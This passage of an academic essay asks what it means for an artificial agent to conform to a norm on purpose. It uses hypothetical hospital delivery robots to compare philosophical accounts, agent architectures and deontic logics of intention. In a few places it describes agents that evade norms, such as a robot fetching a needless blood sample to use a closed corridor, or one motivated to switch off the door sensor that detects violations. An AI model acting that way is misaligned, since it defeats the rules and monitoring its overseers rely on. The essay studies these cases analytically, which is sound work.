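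Tax avoidance, another of Passerini Glazel's examples, differs from theft because the avoider can comply with the law as worded. A robot could do something similar if the hospital banned only *entering* the corridor between 9 and 11. It could drive in at 8:59 and wait inside until someone on the ward needed it. This robot satisfies the rule as worded, aims to do so, and would adjust if the wording changed. It conforms on purpose, so that it can be in the corridor. A nurse might object that the hospital's real norm is to leave the patients in peace, and that the robot violates it. The nurse and the robot's owner would then disagree about what the norm is, but could still agree about the robot's aim.

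### Conforming out of habit

An experienced driver stops at a red light without thinking about the law. The driver has internalised the norm, meaning that an agent has come to act on it without weighing sanctions, and sometimes without deliberating. It is unclear whether the driver conforms on purpose, because the driver seems to have no aim when braking.

Castelfranchi describes how such habits can form. At first, a person has to recognise that something is a norm, see that it applies to them, adopt the goal of conforming, decide whether to pursue it, and form an intention. After enough repetition, a red light triggers a driver to stop directly, without calling the norm to mind. But if an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind, the driver may still remember that crossing on red is forbidden and decide that it is better to break the rule.

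This is probably not the only way such a habit begins. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, argue that people conform to social norms through a mixture of mechanisms that differ between norms and between individuals. They cite the philosopher Daniel Kelly's distinction between *internalisation*, in which people acquire a norm automatically, and *avowal*, in which they adopt it deliberately to regulate themselves. A definition of purposive conformity should therefore not assume that the habit began in a particular way.

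One possible answer is that a standing aim is enough. The driver still aims to obey traffic law while thinking about dinner, just as a person who intends to fly home on Sunday still intends to while asleep. The aim becomes evident when something unusual happens, such as the ambulance arriving or the law changing.

Another answer is that past adoption is enough. The driver once decided to obey red lights, and the habit carries out that decision. This answer has trouble with norms that people absorbed as children and never decided to adopt. It also counts habits that began with an aim to conform but have outlasted it. Passerini Glazel describes a family that eats fish every Friday because earlier generations followed a Catholic norm, which the family has since abandoned. Suppose one member decided decades ago to follow the norm, has since left the church, and still buys fish because it is Friday.

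An outsider who only watched the meals could not tell whether the norm still existed. Passerini Glazel suggests watching how others react when someone cooks meat on a Friday. A rebuke is good evidence of a norm, and the paper calls such reactions "nomotrophic" (with an "h") because they nourish the norm.

The remaining answer is that people who conform out of habit don't do so on purpose, because a purpose has to be active at the time of the act. Hart's contrast between habits and rules gives this some support. People can have a habit without knowing it, and they don't normally hold themselves to it. As Shapiro remarks, hardly anyone thinks that they should have said "um" more often today. But drivers who stop at red lights out of habit do reproach themselves for running one. Denying that they stop on purpose would also mean that a learner who struggles to remember the rule conforms on purpose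 but no longer does so after becoming good at it.

The same three answers apply to a robot that drives from a route table. For every hour and destination, the table specifies a route, and between 9 and 11 it specifies the long way round the ward. The robot never deliberates about the corridor. Such a table could have at least three histories:

- **Factory table.** The designer read the hospital's rule and wrote the table. The robot has no record of the rule.
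- **Linked table.** The robot worked out the table from the rulebook, and works it out again whenever the rulebook changes.
- **Orphaned table.** The robot worked out the table from the rulebook, but a later software update cut the link between them.

| Route table | Purposive if a standing aim is enough? | Purposive if past adoption is enough? | Purposive if the aim must be active now? | Route after the hospital lifts the rule |
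|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | no | no | no | way round |
| Linked | yes | yes | no | corridor |
| Orphaned | no | yes | no | way round |

Only the standing-aim answer separates the linked table from the other two, and only the robot with the linked table adapts when the rule changes. Someone who favours past adoption could also count the factory table, because the designer adopted the rule on the robot's behalf, but they would then have to say that robot U conforms on purpose if an engineer deleted the corridor from its map for the same reason.

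K stores a copy of the rule, so a standing aim has to involve more than that. The aim has to control the table, so that the robot's routes change when its understanding of what the rule requires changes. P lacked this control when its steering unit crashed and its wheels would have turned left whatever the message contained. The control can be delayed. A robot that updates its table at midnight may break a rule that the hospital introduced at noon, but it still has the aim and is only working from an out-of-date rulebook. If it updated the table once in ten years, the claim that it aimed to keep the *current* rule would be much weaker, though there is no obvious point at which the claim becomes false.

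### The regress of interpretations

Even the robot with the linked table has to read the rulebook correctly, and reading a rule seems to require further rules. This leads to a famous problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The argument applies to the corridor as follows.

1. An agent that follows a rule, and does not just happen to satisfy it, acts on its understanding of what the rule requires.
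2. A rule is general, so the agent has to interpret it. "Robots must keep out of the ward corridor from 9 to 11" leaves open whether a robot with its front wheels over the threshold is out.
3. An interpretation is another general statement, such as "a robot is in the corridor if any part of it is past the door frame". An agent can apply this correctly or incorrectly.
4. To apply it correctly, the agent has to follow a rule for applying it, and that rule needs an interpretation too.
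5. The series has no end, so no agent can ever follow a rule.

People clearly do follow rules, so something in the argument must be wrong. Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they do. He wrote that at some point he follows the rule blindly.

An appeal to intentions doesn't stop the regress. The philosopher Jean-Charles Pelland considers someone who explains adding as intending to count both numbers. A sceptic can ask how this intention differs from an intention to "quount", which matches counting in every case so far but diverges later. This raises a second problem: how to determine *which* rule an agent is following. A year of P's trips fits "keep out from 9 to 11" and "keep out from 9 to 11 until next June" equally well.

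The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars discussed a version of the regress that concerns learning. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, and learners have to understand the rules before they can obey them, they already need a language in which to understand them. Sellars answered that some behaviour falls between obeying a rule and satisfying it by accident, and he called this pattern-governed behaviour. A parent who knows the rules corrects a child's mistakes, and the child comes to speak correctly *because of* the rules without having them in mind. The robot with the factory table is a close parallel, since the designer chose its routes to fit the rule but the robot itself does not aim to keep it.

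Paul Boghossian has argued that some rule-following must be blind. If following a rule always meant acting on an intention, the agent would have to infer from that intention what to do in each case. But inferring also means following rules, so it would require another intention and another inference, and so on. At some point, the agent must move from one thought to the next without consulting an intention about how to do it.

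One explanation is that this blind step is just a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way. Saul Kripke, whose 1982 book on Wittgenstein made the sceptic's challenge famous, objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If a robot's clock runs fast in hot weather, the robot is disposed to enter the corridor too early on hot days. The disposition alone does not make this an error, because a robot that correctly follows a rule with an exception for hot days could have the same disposition.

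Philip Pettit's reply keeps the disposition but explains how an agent can misapply the rule. Examples of a rule incline an agent to continue in a certain way, and this inclination identifies the rule only as it operates in favourable conditions. If an agent's responses conflict with its earlier ones or with other people's, it assumes that something has interfered and looks for the cause. A robot could do a simple version of this by comparing its clock with other robots' clocks and tracing a disagreement to the heat.

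It is easy to see where a conventional robot stops consulting rules. The planner looks up the rulebook and the processor carries out the planner's instructions, but the circuits in the processor do not look up anything. The definition of purposive conformity allows for this, because P has to aim to keep the corridor rule but need not aim to keep the rules by which it reads the rulebook. If Boghossian is right, people could not aim to keep the rules at every level either.

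Kripke's objection still leaves open where a robot's standards come from. He argued that a machine's physical make-up does not determine whether it is malfunctioning, because that depends on what its designer meant it to do. P's standard of correctness would then be partly its designer's. This need not be a problem if the hospital has the designer's specification, but, as with learned steering, no full specification exists for a robot that uses a trained neural network to interpret rules written in ordinary language. Pettit's account suggests checking whether such a robot detects and corrects its own misreadings. Boghossian, however, found dispositional explanations of rule-following unconvincing and was willing to consider that it might be a basic notion that cannot be defined in other terms. If so, an engineer could build every mechanism in Pettit's account without settling whether the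 robot follows rules.

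## How agent architectures turn norms into reasons for action

Computer scientists have built agents that act on norms since the 1990s, mostly without taking sides in the dispute over what rule-following is. Their designs differ in where the norm enters the program and in what then makes the agent conform. The three robots that know the corridor rule all go the long way, but for different reasons. K ignores the rule and goes that way because of an errand, P does so because of the rule, and S does so because of the penalty. An engineer who wants P needs a design that makes P a different program from K and S.

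### From a belief to a goal

In *The Mental Path of Norms*, Conte and Castelfranchi (2006) treat a norm as an object with two sides, one in society and one in the minds of agents. On the mental side, Castelfranchi describes a path from the beliefs that a norm exists and applies, through the goal of doing what it requires, to an intention. In his terms, an agent accepts the norm when it forms that goal. Deciding to pursue the goal is a separate step, so an agent can accept a norm and still decide to break it.

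K has the beliefs but never forms the goal. P and S go all the way to an intention.

Castelfranchi objects to treating norms only as limits on how an agent pursues its own goals, because norms also give agents goals they would not otherwise have. For example, a delivery robot has no goal of returning trays by noon until a rule requires it. He therefore thinks that duties are not a kind of desire, and that an agent's architecture needs more than beliefs, desires and intentions.

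His definition of adopting someone else's goal shows how a program can represent "because of the norm":

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

Agent *x* adopts *y*'s goal *p* if *x* has the goal *p* relative to its belief that *y* has the goal *p*. "Relative" means that *x* has the goal because of this belief and keeps it only as long as the belief lasts. Cohen and Levesque's logic of intention contains the same idea. For the corridor rule, *x* is P, *y* is the hospital, and *p* is "P is outside the corridor from 9 to 11". When P learns that the hospital has lifted the rule, it loses the belief and with it the goal. If the hospital moves the closed hours, P acquires a new belief and a new goal. Robot E, which has the goal of keeping the corridor empty whatever the rule is, does not fit this definition because its goal does not depend on its beliefs about the hospital's goals.

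S fits the formula as well as P does. Its goal of staying out depends on two beliefs, that the rule is in force and that breaking it brings a penalty. Castelfranchi allows for this, since an agent can adopt a goal for its own sake, for a private return, or as part of a joint project. For example, a shopkeeper adopts a customer's goal of getting dinner in order to earn money. To distinguish P from S, a program therefore has to record the agent's purpose in adopting the goal.

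The formula also covers agents that do not aim to conform. Castelfranchi notes that it might cover imitation, where an agent wants something merely because somebody else does. A harder case is a hypothetical hospital robot, T. Porters park trolleys in the ward corridor whenever the hospital bans robots from it. T has noticed this, so when it believes the ban is in force, it forms the goal of staying out to avoid getting stuck. T has this goal because of its belief about the rule and would drop the goal without that belief, but it has no interest in keeping the rule. If it learned that the porters had left the trolleys elsewhere, it would use the corridor despite the ban.

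Castelfranchi suggests changing what the agent wants, so that *x* has the goal that *y* *obtains* *p*:

R-Goal(x, Obtain(y, p), Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

This excludes T, which does not aim to give the hospital what it wants. But Castelfranchi adds that *y* obtains *p* only if *y* knows that *p* is true. Taken literally, this condition means that P would fail in its aim whenever the door sensor was off, because the hospital would not know that P had stayed out. An engineer building P would probably omit this condition.

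Adopting a norm differs from doing a favour in two further ways. The agent adopts the goal partly because the authority wants it to, and the norm addresses a whole class of agents that the agent finds it belongs to. Castelfranchi infers that an agent that has adopted a norm will also expect the rest of the class to keep it, and will be disappointed if they don't. P can stay out of the corridor without these expectations, although they would help the hospital if they led P to report other robots.

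### EMIL-A and the internalising agent

EMIL-A is an agent architecture for simulating how norms emerge and spread. Its recognition module assesses whether anything other agents do or say expresses a norm. If so, the agent forms a normative belief, which other modules can use to generate a normative goal and a decision.

Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, studied what normative beliefs contribute. In most earlier simulations, agents conformed by learning from others and imitating them, so a norm was hard to distinguish from a common habit. Campennì and his co-authors instead defined a norm as behaviour that spreads because the corresponding commands and beliefs spread. In their simulation, agents moved among several social settings until a barrier suddenly stopped them from changing settings. Agents with a norm-recognition module then formed new normative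 beliefs, and so new norms, regardless of which actions were most common.

An agent that only imitates the most frequent action could not do this. Suppose most of the hospital's robots are copies of K without errands, so they drive through the ward all morning. A robot that imitates the majority will drive through too. A robot that can recognise norms might hear a nurse object and come to believe that robots must stay out, but it would still need a reason to act on this belief.

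*Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version, EMIL-I-A, which supplies two reasons, one after the other. The agent has three normative beliefs: that the norm exists, that it applies to the agent, and that others enforce it. At first, the agent is a version of S, adopting the normative goal to avoid punishment or gain rewards. It uses experience to estimate its chance of being punished, and breaks the norm if the chance is low enough.

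Internalisation cuts the link between the goal and the belief about enforcement. The agent then complies without calculating, whether or not anyone would punish a violation, so S has become something like P. Two conditions have to be met. The agent's calculation must have produced the same decision at least ten times in a row, and the norm's *salience* must have reached its maximum of 1. Salience is the agent's estimate of how important the norm is in its group, and it depends on six cues:

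| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent's own compliance or violation | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Sanctions | +0.99 |
| Explicit appeals to the norm | +0.99 |
| Compliance by neighbours | +0.33 |
| Punishments | +0.33 |
| Violations that nobody punishes | −0.66 |

Punishing an agent here means only making it worse off, while sanctioning it also means telling it that its act broke a norm. Holding a robot in its bay for ten minutes without explanation would be a punishment.

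Villatoro and his co-authors describe two deeper levels of internalisation that they did not implement. At the intermediate level, the agent pursues the goal regardless of the normative belief, like someone who became a vegetarian for ethical reasons and now simply dislikes meat. At the deepest level, the agent acts automatically, like a driver braking at a red light. Only the level they implemented resembles P. The vegetarian has become more like E, whose goal no longer depends on a norm.

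The test of the EMIL-I-A design used a simulated market where agents provide services to each other. Sharing a service occupies the provider for a while, so an agent does best by using other agents' services and never sharing its own. The two competing norms are to always share and to share only when the quality will be high. The population consisted of 50 agents, with varying proportions of EMIL-I-A agents and agents that learned only from payoffs. The payoff learners keep a running estimate of what each action earns and do not consider whether an action satisfies a norm.

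The share of successful transactions rose with the number of EMIL-I-A agents. These agents switched from the norm of always sharing to the norm of sharing only at high quality when providers' capacity suddenly fell, and they switched back when customers became less demanding. The norms spread when 10 per cent of agents knew them at the start, but when none did, no agent ever recognised them.

This is good evidence that a group does better with EMIL-I-A agents than with payoff learners, but weaker evidence that internalisation is the reason. EMIL-I-A agents punish violators without considering their own payoff, while payoff learners never punish, because punishing lowers theirs. Adding EMIL-I-A agents therefore also adds punishment. A comparison with agents that recognise norms and punish violators, but still calculate their own advantage, would separate the effect of internalisation from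 that of punishment.

An internalised norm is also harder to lose than P's aim. The agent gives up the norm only when both its salience has fallen to 0 and another norm for the same situation has become more salient. If the hospital lifted the corridor rule without replacing it, the second condition would never be met. None of the six cues is an announcement of a norm's repeal, and the robot's own trips round the ward would count as evidence that the norm still mattered. An EMIL-I-A robot might therefore keep taking the long way. The design suits social norms, which usually fade without anyone repealing them, better than it suits a rulebook.

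### Priorities and motives

In *Deliberative Normative Agents*, Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000) proposed an architecture in which an agent represents norms explicitly and can decide to break one. An adopted norm can act as a meta-goal, a goal about how the agent chooses its other goals and its plans. Such a meta-goal is close to P's aim of keeping whatever rule is in force. However, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) point out in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* that the proposal specifies which decisions the agent has to make but not how to make them.

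The BOID architecture, which Broersen and other researchers designed, does give a procedure. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these is a separate component with its own rules, and a fixed order of priority settles conflicts between them. The agent applies its rules in that order and skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts what it has already concluded. For the corridor, a robot might have these rules:

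- **Belief:** at ten o'clock, the corridor is closed to robots.
- **Obligation:** if the corridor is closed, stay out of it.
- **Desire:** take the quickest route, which is the corridor.

Robot P ranks obligations above desires, so it concludes that it should stay out of the corridor and then skips its desire. A robot with the reverse order chooses the corridor and skips the obligation.

K is a robot with the reversed order of priority and a stronger desire to collect the temperature log. On a morning with an errand, K takes the long way because of this desire. It then considers its obligation, finds no contradiction, and adds "stay out of the corridor" to its conclusions. K now has a normative goal, which it would lose if the hospital lifted the rule, but the goal has not affected its route. Someone who inspected only the final list of goals could mistake K for P. The two robots differ in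 their order of priority, which shows what K would do if the goal and the desire conflicted.

(This robot is not quite as indifferent to the rule as K. If it had no preference between two routes, the obligation would decide between them.)

A BOID agent cannot change the order in which it ranks its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Criado and her co-authors regard this as a weakness in settings the designer cannot foresee, because no single order is best everywhere. A robot that ranks obligations first will take the long way round even when it is carrying blood to the operating theatre, unless its designer wrote an exception into the rule.

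Other designs in their survey each start from a single motive. Martin Kollingbaum's NoA agents have no goals apart from norms, so a NoA robot would deliver parcels only because it was obliged to. It would break a norm only if two norms conflicted. The agents designed by Fabiola López y López and her colleagues have their own goals and choose among strategies for responding to norms. A "fearful" agent obeys every norm that carries a sanction, a "greedy" one obeys norms that bring rewards, and a "rebellious" one obeys none. These agents have no reason to comply without information about sanctions or rewards, so the obedient ones all resemble S.

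Criado and colleagues combine three motives: self-interest, enforcement, and internalised emotions such as shame and pride. Their example is a software assistant that plans a driver's route and recommends speeds. The driver may want to break a traffic rule to arrive sooner, but is legally responsible for following the assistant's advice. The assistant should therefore weigh the rules roughly as its user would. The designer can give the assistant a different personality by changing the importance of each motive.

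A robot that gives weight only to enforcement is the same as S. A robot that gives weight only to the emotions stays out of the corridor even when the door sensor is off, as P does, but it is less clear whether it keeps the rule for the rule's own sake. Castelfranchi classes conforming to avoid a sanction as sub-ideal, whether the sanction is external or internal. If shame works like a penalty that the robot imposes on itself, the robot would have a reason to switch off its shame, just as S has a reason to switch off the sensor. P would gain nothing by switching off either one. The robot with shame would still conform on purpose, as P does, but as a means of avoiding shame.

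Combining motives also makes it harder to say why the robot complied. Suppose self-interest, the penalty and shame all favour the long way on a given morning, and any one of them would have been enough. The robot's overall willingness to comply does not show which motive explains its choice. If an engineer removes one motive at a time, the robot will still go the long way in every test, which would suggest that none of them mattered. Removing two at a time shows that each was sufficient on its own.

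### Norms as terms in a reward

Many newer agents have no separate component for goals. They choose the actions with the highest expected total reward, and the designer can include a norm by penalizing violations. The payoff learners in the market simulation, for example, comply if others punish them often enough, but they learn only that one action yields more reward than another. They conform unwittingly, like the robot that stored "14 minutes" for the corridor without knowing why.

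Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, give their agents beliefs about norms as well as a cost for violating them. The agent's reward becomes

R′ = R − Σ_N P(N | h) Σ_{v ∈ N} C(v) · v(h)

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *h* is the history so far, and *N* is a possible set of norms. P(N | h) is how strongly the agent believes, given that history, that *N* is the set in force. For each norm *v* in *N*, v(h) is 1 if the agent has violated it and 0 if not, and C(v) is the penalty the agent assigns to violating it. The agent therefore subtracts the expected penalty for its violations from its ordinary reward.

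C(v) represents the weight the agent gives to the norm itself, while any penalty from others would reduce *R*. P has a positive C(v). K and S both have a C(v) of zero, but S includes the hospital's penalty in *R*. If P assigns the same C(v) to violating any rule the hospital might make, it will also adapt when the hospital changes the rule, because its beliefs will update to the new one.

In practice, the agents take one of two shortcuts: they comply with every norm they consider likely enough, or they draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs and follow it for a while. They penalize violations of prohibitions when planning, but when an obligation comes into force, they switch to pursuing the required result as a goal. A reward-based design can therefore include normative goals.

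Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested how agents learn norms in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river that gets dirty. A newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, five of which the others were following. On average, it learned 83 per cent of the actual norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it came to believe in were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that agents must not move when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. The others had never moved at such times because they cleaned the river too regularly for it to get that dirty. The newcomer had mistaken accidental conformity for evidence of a norm. Similarly, a robot that watched K on its errands could conclude that robots have a duty to drive past the medicine fridge.

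In another experiment, newcomers replaced agents that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. One reason was that newcomers had fewer chances to see anyone fulfil an obligation. Another may have been that agents resampled the norms they would follow every ten steps, so an agent on its way to clean the river could drop the obligation halfway and go back to picking apples. These agents had normative goals but lacked the persistence that Bratman considers part of intention.

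*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* argues against putting penalties for violations into the reward, because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. The thesis builds on norm-guided reinforcement learning, a design by the computer scientist Emery Neufeld. The agent learns to estimate separately how much reward and how many violations each action will lead to. Among the actions with the fewest estimated violations, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

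In the thesis's example, a driverless taxi has to pick up a waiting customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to a parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to a parking space at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to a parking space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If it instead subtracted a penalty of 30 for each violation, stopping in the road would be worth 70 and would win. (A variant in the thesis tolerates a small expected number of violations in return for a better reward, so the ranking need not be absolute.)

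During training, a separate program judges whether the agent has violated a norm. It combines arguments from stakeholders such as the taxi company and the police, who may recognise exceptions. The designer can remove this judge before deployment. The taxi can then estimate that an action involves no violations without any record of the rules, which makes it a borderline case of knowing conformity. An operator can still switch a norm on or off if the taxi's training included that option, but the taxi needs more training to take account of a new or amended norm. A hospital robot built this way could return to the corridor when the hospital lifted the rule, but it would not adapt if the hospital moved the closed hours to the afternoon, because the only information it receives about the rule is whether it is in force.

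The thesis also describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent brings about an exception in order to escape a norm. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed out. Similarly, if the hospital let robots carrying blood use the corridor, a robot might pick up a blood sample it had no need to deliver. The thesis defines avoidance without mentioning intentions. Roughly, an agent avoids a norm if it caused the exception itself and could have reached its goal while complying with the norm. The robot meets both conditions, since it fetched the sample and could have taken the longer route.

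### One decision in two programs

Suppose two robots each have a delivery on the far side of the ward at ten o'clock, and the hospital has abolished the penalty. One robot has normative goals and ranks them above its other goals.

1. It reads the rulebook and forms the belief that delivery robots must keep out of the ward corridor from 9 to 11.
2. It checks its own type and its clock, and concludes that the rule applies to it now.
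3. It forms the goal of keeping out, relative to these beliefs.
4. It compares this goal with its goal of delivering quickly, and the priority order turns keeping out into an intention.
5. Its planner discards every route through the corridor and returns the long way.

The other robot maximises expected reward. It loses 1 point for each minute of driving and 3 points for breaking a rule, and it assigns a 90 per cent probability to the corridor rule being in force. The expected reward is −4 − 0.9 × 3 = −6.7 points for the corridor and −6 for the long way, so the robot takes the long way.

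At eleven o'clock, both robots start using the corridor again. If the hospital moves the closed hours, both adapt once they learn of the change. They differ when the long way becomes slower or the rule becomes less certain. If a broken lift makes the long way take 8 minutes, the reward robot uses the corridor and the other robot still goes round. The reward robot also uses the corridor if it is less than two-thirds sure of the rule, because the expected penalty for a violation is then less than the 2 minutes saved.

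But these differences come from the settings, not from the type of program. A penalty of 100 points for a violation would keep the reward robot out in both cases. The designer of the goal-based robot could let it drop the normative goal whenever keeping that goal would delay it by more than three minutes.

The reward robot seems to conform on purpose, even if its aim is weak. An ordinary route planner with a heavy penalty on the corridor also avoids violations, but it does not aim to keep the rule. The robot differs because its penalty applies to whatever it believes the rule to be. It looks for permitted routes, rejects plans that would break the rule, and changes its behaviour when the rule changes. Someone who thinks a real aim must resist being reconsidered at every step could reasonably disagree, and the agents that abandoned the river halfway would support their case.

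### Three robots in five designs

An engineer could build a close counterpart of each robot in any of the more detailed designs:

| Design | K | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMIL-I-A | has not internalised the norm, and expects no punishment | has internalised the norm | has not internalised the norm, and expects punishment |
| BOID | desires above obligations | obligations above desires | desires above obligations, with a strong desire to avoid the penalty |
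| Criado and colleagues | weight on self-interest only | weight on emotions, if these amount to caring about the rule | weight on enforcement |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | no violation cost, penalty ignored | positive violation cost | no violation cost, penalty included in the reward |
| Separate estimate of violations | estimate ignored | estimate ranked above reward | estimate ignored, penalty included in the reward |

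Several of these programs therefore implement purposive conformity in some form, and an engineer who knows the design can check whether a particular robot has it, but the check depends on the design. For a BOID robot, the engineer looks at the order of priority, and for one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, at the violation cost. Checking for a positive violation cost is useless for a BOID robot, which has no violation cost, and for a robot from another manufacturer whose design has neither an order of priority nor a violation cost.

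A general definition would have to identify what P's entries in the table have in common. In every row, P's route depends on what P believes the rule to be, and believing that the corridor is closed makes P stay out. The same is true of T, although T stays out only because it expects to find trolleys there.

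## Can existing formal tools define purposive conformity?

Logicians already have operators for action, knowledge, obligation and intention, which are most of what a general definition of purposive conformity would need. A brief search found no published definition, but one may exist, because the search did not cover the proceedings of the main conferences on deontic logic and multi-agent systems or the later work of Areces and colleagues.

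Formal definitions of compliance usually leave motives out. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) counts a choice as compliant unless making it entails violating an obligation. If Jade has to drive on the left, choosing to drive on the right is non-compliant whatever her reasons. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* separates non-compliance from violation, because an agent that does not do what a norm requires has not violated it if an exception defeats the norm. This distinction also depends only on the norms and the facts. The logic of knowingly complying has no operator for intention.

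### Adding an intention

Broersen's analysis of the guilty mind had no operator for intentions, but he added one in 2011. According to Ramírez Abarca's *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), Broersen wrote "agent *a* intentionally sees to it that φ" as Iₐ[a]φ, and said that an agent acts unintentionally when it sees to it that φ without intending to.

Ramírez Abarca's own version represents an intention as the set of situations in which the agent gets what it intends. An agent can have several intentions at the moment of choosing, but any two of them must overlap, so no two conflict. Iₐφ is true if φ is true in every situation in at least one of these sets. An agent intentionally sees to it that φ if it sees to it that φ and intends to.

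*A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) combines intention, knowledge and obligation to define four degrees of praise for an agent that does what it ought to do. The hospital's robots illustrate all four, at least on the intended reading.

| Praise | Knows it is doing it | Intends to do it | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | no | no | takes the right unlabelled lift by luck, without trying |
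| Low | no | yes | tries to comply, and guesses the right lift |
| Middle | yes | no | K |
| Highest | yes | yes | P and S |

The highest degree is the obvious candidate for a definition. If the agent must also know about the obligation, it conforms on purpose when

Kₐ(O[a]φ ∧ [a]φ) ∧ Iₐ[a]φ

The first part is the formula for knowing conformity, and the second adds the intention. The formula excludes the robot that guesses the right lift, which does conform on purpose, but dropping the requirement of knowledge would fix that. (Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, went the other way. There, an agent is "motivationally responsible" for a result only if it brings it about both knowingly and intentionally, and could knowingly have prevented it.)

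The larger problem is that the formula also covers robots that do not aim to conform. Robot E wants to keep the corridor empty, whatever the rule is. The logic distinguishes intending that something happen from intending to do it oneself, as when a dictator intends a bombing without intending to press the button. So suppose E has the narrower aim of keeping itself out of the corridor from 9 to 11. At ten o'clock, E ought to stay out, knows this, knows that it is staying out, and intends to stay out. It satisfies every part of the formula, yet it would stay out even if the hospital required it to use the corridor.

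### Intending the side effects

K satisfies the formula too, despite its place in the table. Suppose K knows that it can collect the temperature log only from the long way. It intends to collect the log, so one of its intentions contains only situations in which it does so. In all of them, K also keeps itself out of the corridor. K therefore intends to stay out, by the definition of Iₐ.

An agent in this logic intends everything that follows from what it intends, and everything that it knew beforehand would follow. Logicians call this property closure, and it causes what they call the side-effect problem. The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt, but does not intend the pain.

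Ramírez Abarca defends closure. The agents in the logic are ideal reasoners who know every consequence of what they know. Ramírez Abarca doubts that a patient could intend a filling without intending the pain if the pain followed from the filling in every possible configuration of the world and the patient knew this with certainty.

Being certain of an effect does not seem to make it intended, though. K can be certain that collecting the log will keep it out of the corridor even though staying out plays no part in its planning. K has two intentions in the logic, but only one by Bratman's marks.

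Ramírez Abarca also defines a narrower, "deliberative" intention. An agent deliberatively intends φ if it intends φ and did not already know, before anyone chose, that φ would happen in any case. This removes tautologies and foregone conclusions from an agent's intentions. It does not remove K's staying out of the ward, because K could have driven through it. According to Ramírez Abarca, the earlier logics of Broersen and of Cohen and Levesque have the same limit, since they treat a side effect as unintended only if the agent already knew or believed that it would occur.

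The formula has another weakness, which would remain even without closure. It requires an action and an intention at the same time, but it does not require the intention to influence the action. The BOID version of K adds "stay out of the corridor" to its conclusions after its errand has determined the route. It has the intention and performs the action, but it would act the same way without the intention.

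### Intending to do whatever is obligatory

E aims at an act that the rule happens to require, whereas P aims at the act *because* the rule requires it. One way to express this is to put the obligation inside the intention:

Iₐ(O[a]φ → [a]φ)

Purposive conformity could be defined as the agent intending that if it ought to see to it that φ, then it does so. This definition fails to separate P from E because intention is closed under logical consequence, meaning that an agent that intends something also intends whatever follows from it. E intends to keep itself out of the corridor. A conditional is true whenever its second part is true, so in every situation where E keeps itself out, it is also true that *if* E ought to keep itself out, it does. E therefore intends this conditional too, and meets the definition.

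A conditional is also true whenever its first part is false. Agents in this logic intend everything they already know to be unavoidable, so at noon, every robot that knows the ban is over "intends" to obey it. A robot that knows in advance that it is under an obligation also "intends" that obligation. Together with the conditional intention, this implies the plain intention Iₐ[a]φ, so for this robot, intending to stay out if the rule requires it is the same as intending to stay out.

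A better attempt covers every rule the hospital might have by requiring the robot to intend *c*, which stands for "the robot's behaviour satisfies whatever rule is in force". Suppose that early one morning the robots have heard that the hospital may have changed the rule. Either the corridor is closed to them as usual, or workmen need the long way and the robots must use the corridor.

| Situation the robots consider possible | Route that satisfies *c* | E's intended route |
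|---|---|---|
| Corridor closed | way round | way round |
| Corridor compulsory | corridor | way round |

E's intention includes a situation in which E breaks the rule, so E does not intend *c*, whereas P does. Closure causes no problem here, because staying out no longer implies keeping the rule.

Then the robots read the morning's notice, which confirms the usual ban, and rule out the second row. In every remaining situation, satisfying the rule and staying out coincide, so E now intends *c* as well. E would therefore start to conform on purpose after reading the notice, even though it ignores it.

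Robot T passes even before the notice arrives. It wants the quickest clear route, and it avoids the corridor during the ban because porters park trolleys there. The quickest clear route is the long way if the corridor is closed, and the corridor if workmen are on the long way. T gets what it wants only in situations where it also satisfies the rule, so by closure it intends *c*, although it does not care about the rule.

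### Intentions without closure

Some logicians have dropped closure altogether. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that an agent can intend one thing without intending another even when it knows that the two always occur together. In one example, a citizen intends to pay her taxes to avoid legal trouble. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies, and that her taxes can go towards ceremonies only if she pays them. She does not intend to fund the ceremonies, because she has no control over how the monarch spends the money.

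In another example, a customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for a train with a particular number. The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. He intends to hand over a ticket for the train with that number, but he does not intend to hand over a ticket for a train that leaves at 13:00, because times and platforms are irrelevant to his choice.

Khaitovich and Özgün therefore give each agent a *decision problem*, the question of what to do that it is trying to answer. An agent intends φ if

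1. φ is true in every situation where the agent's intentions succeed, and
2. bringing about φ would at least partly solve the agent's decision problem.

Under the second condition, K does not intend to stay out of the corridor, because staying out does not solve K's problem of how to collect the log.

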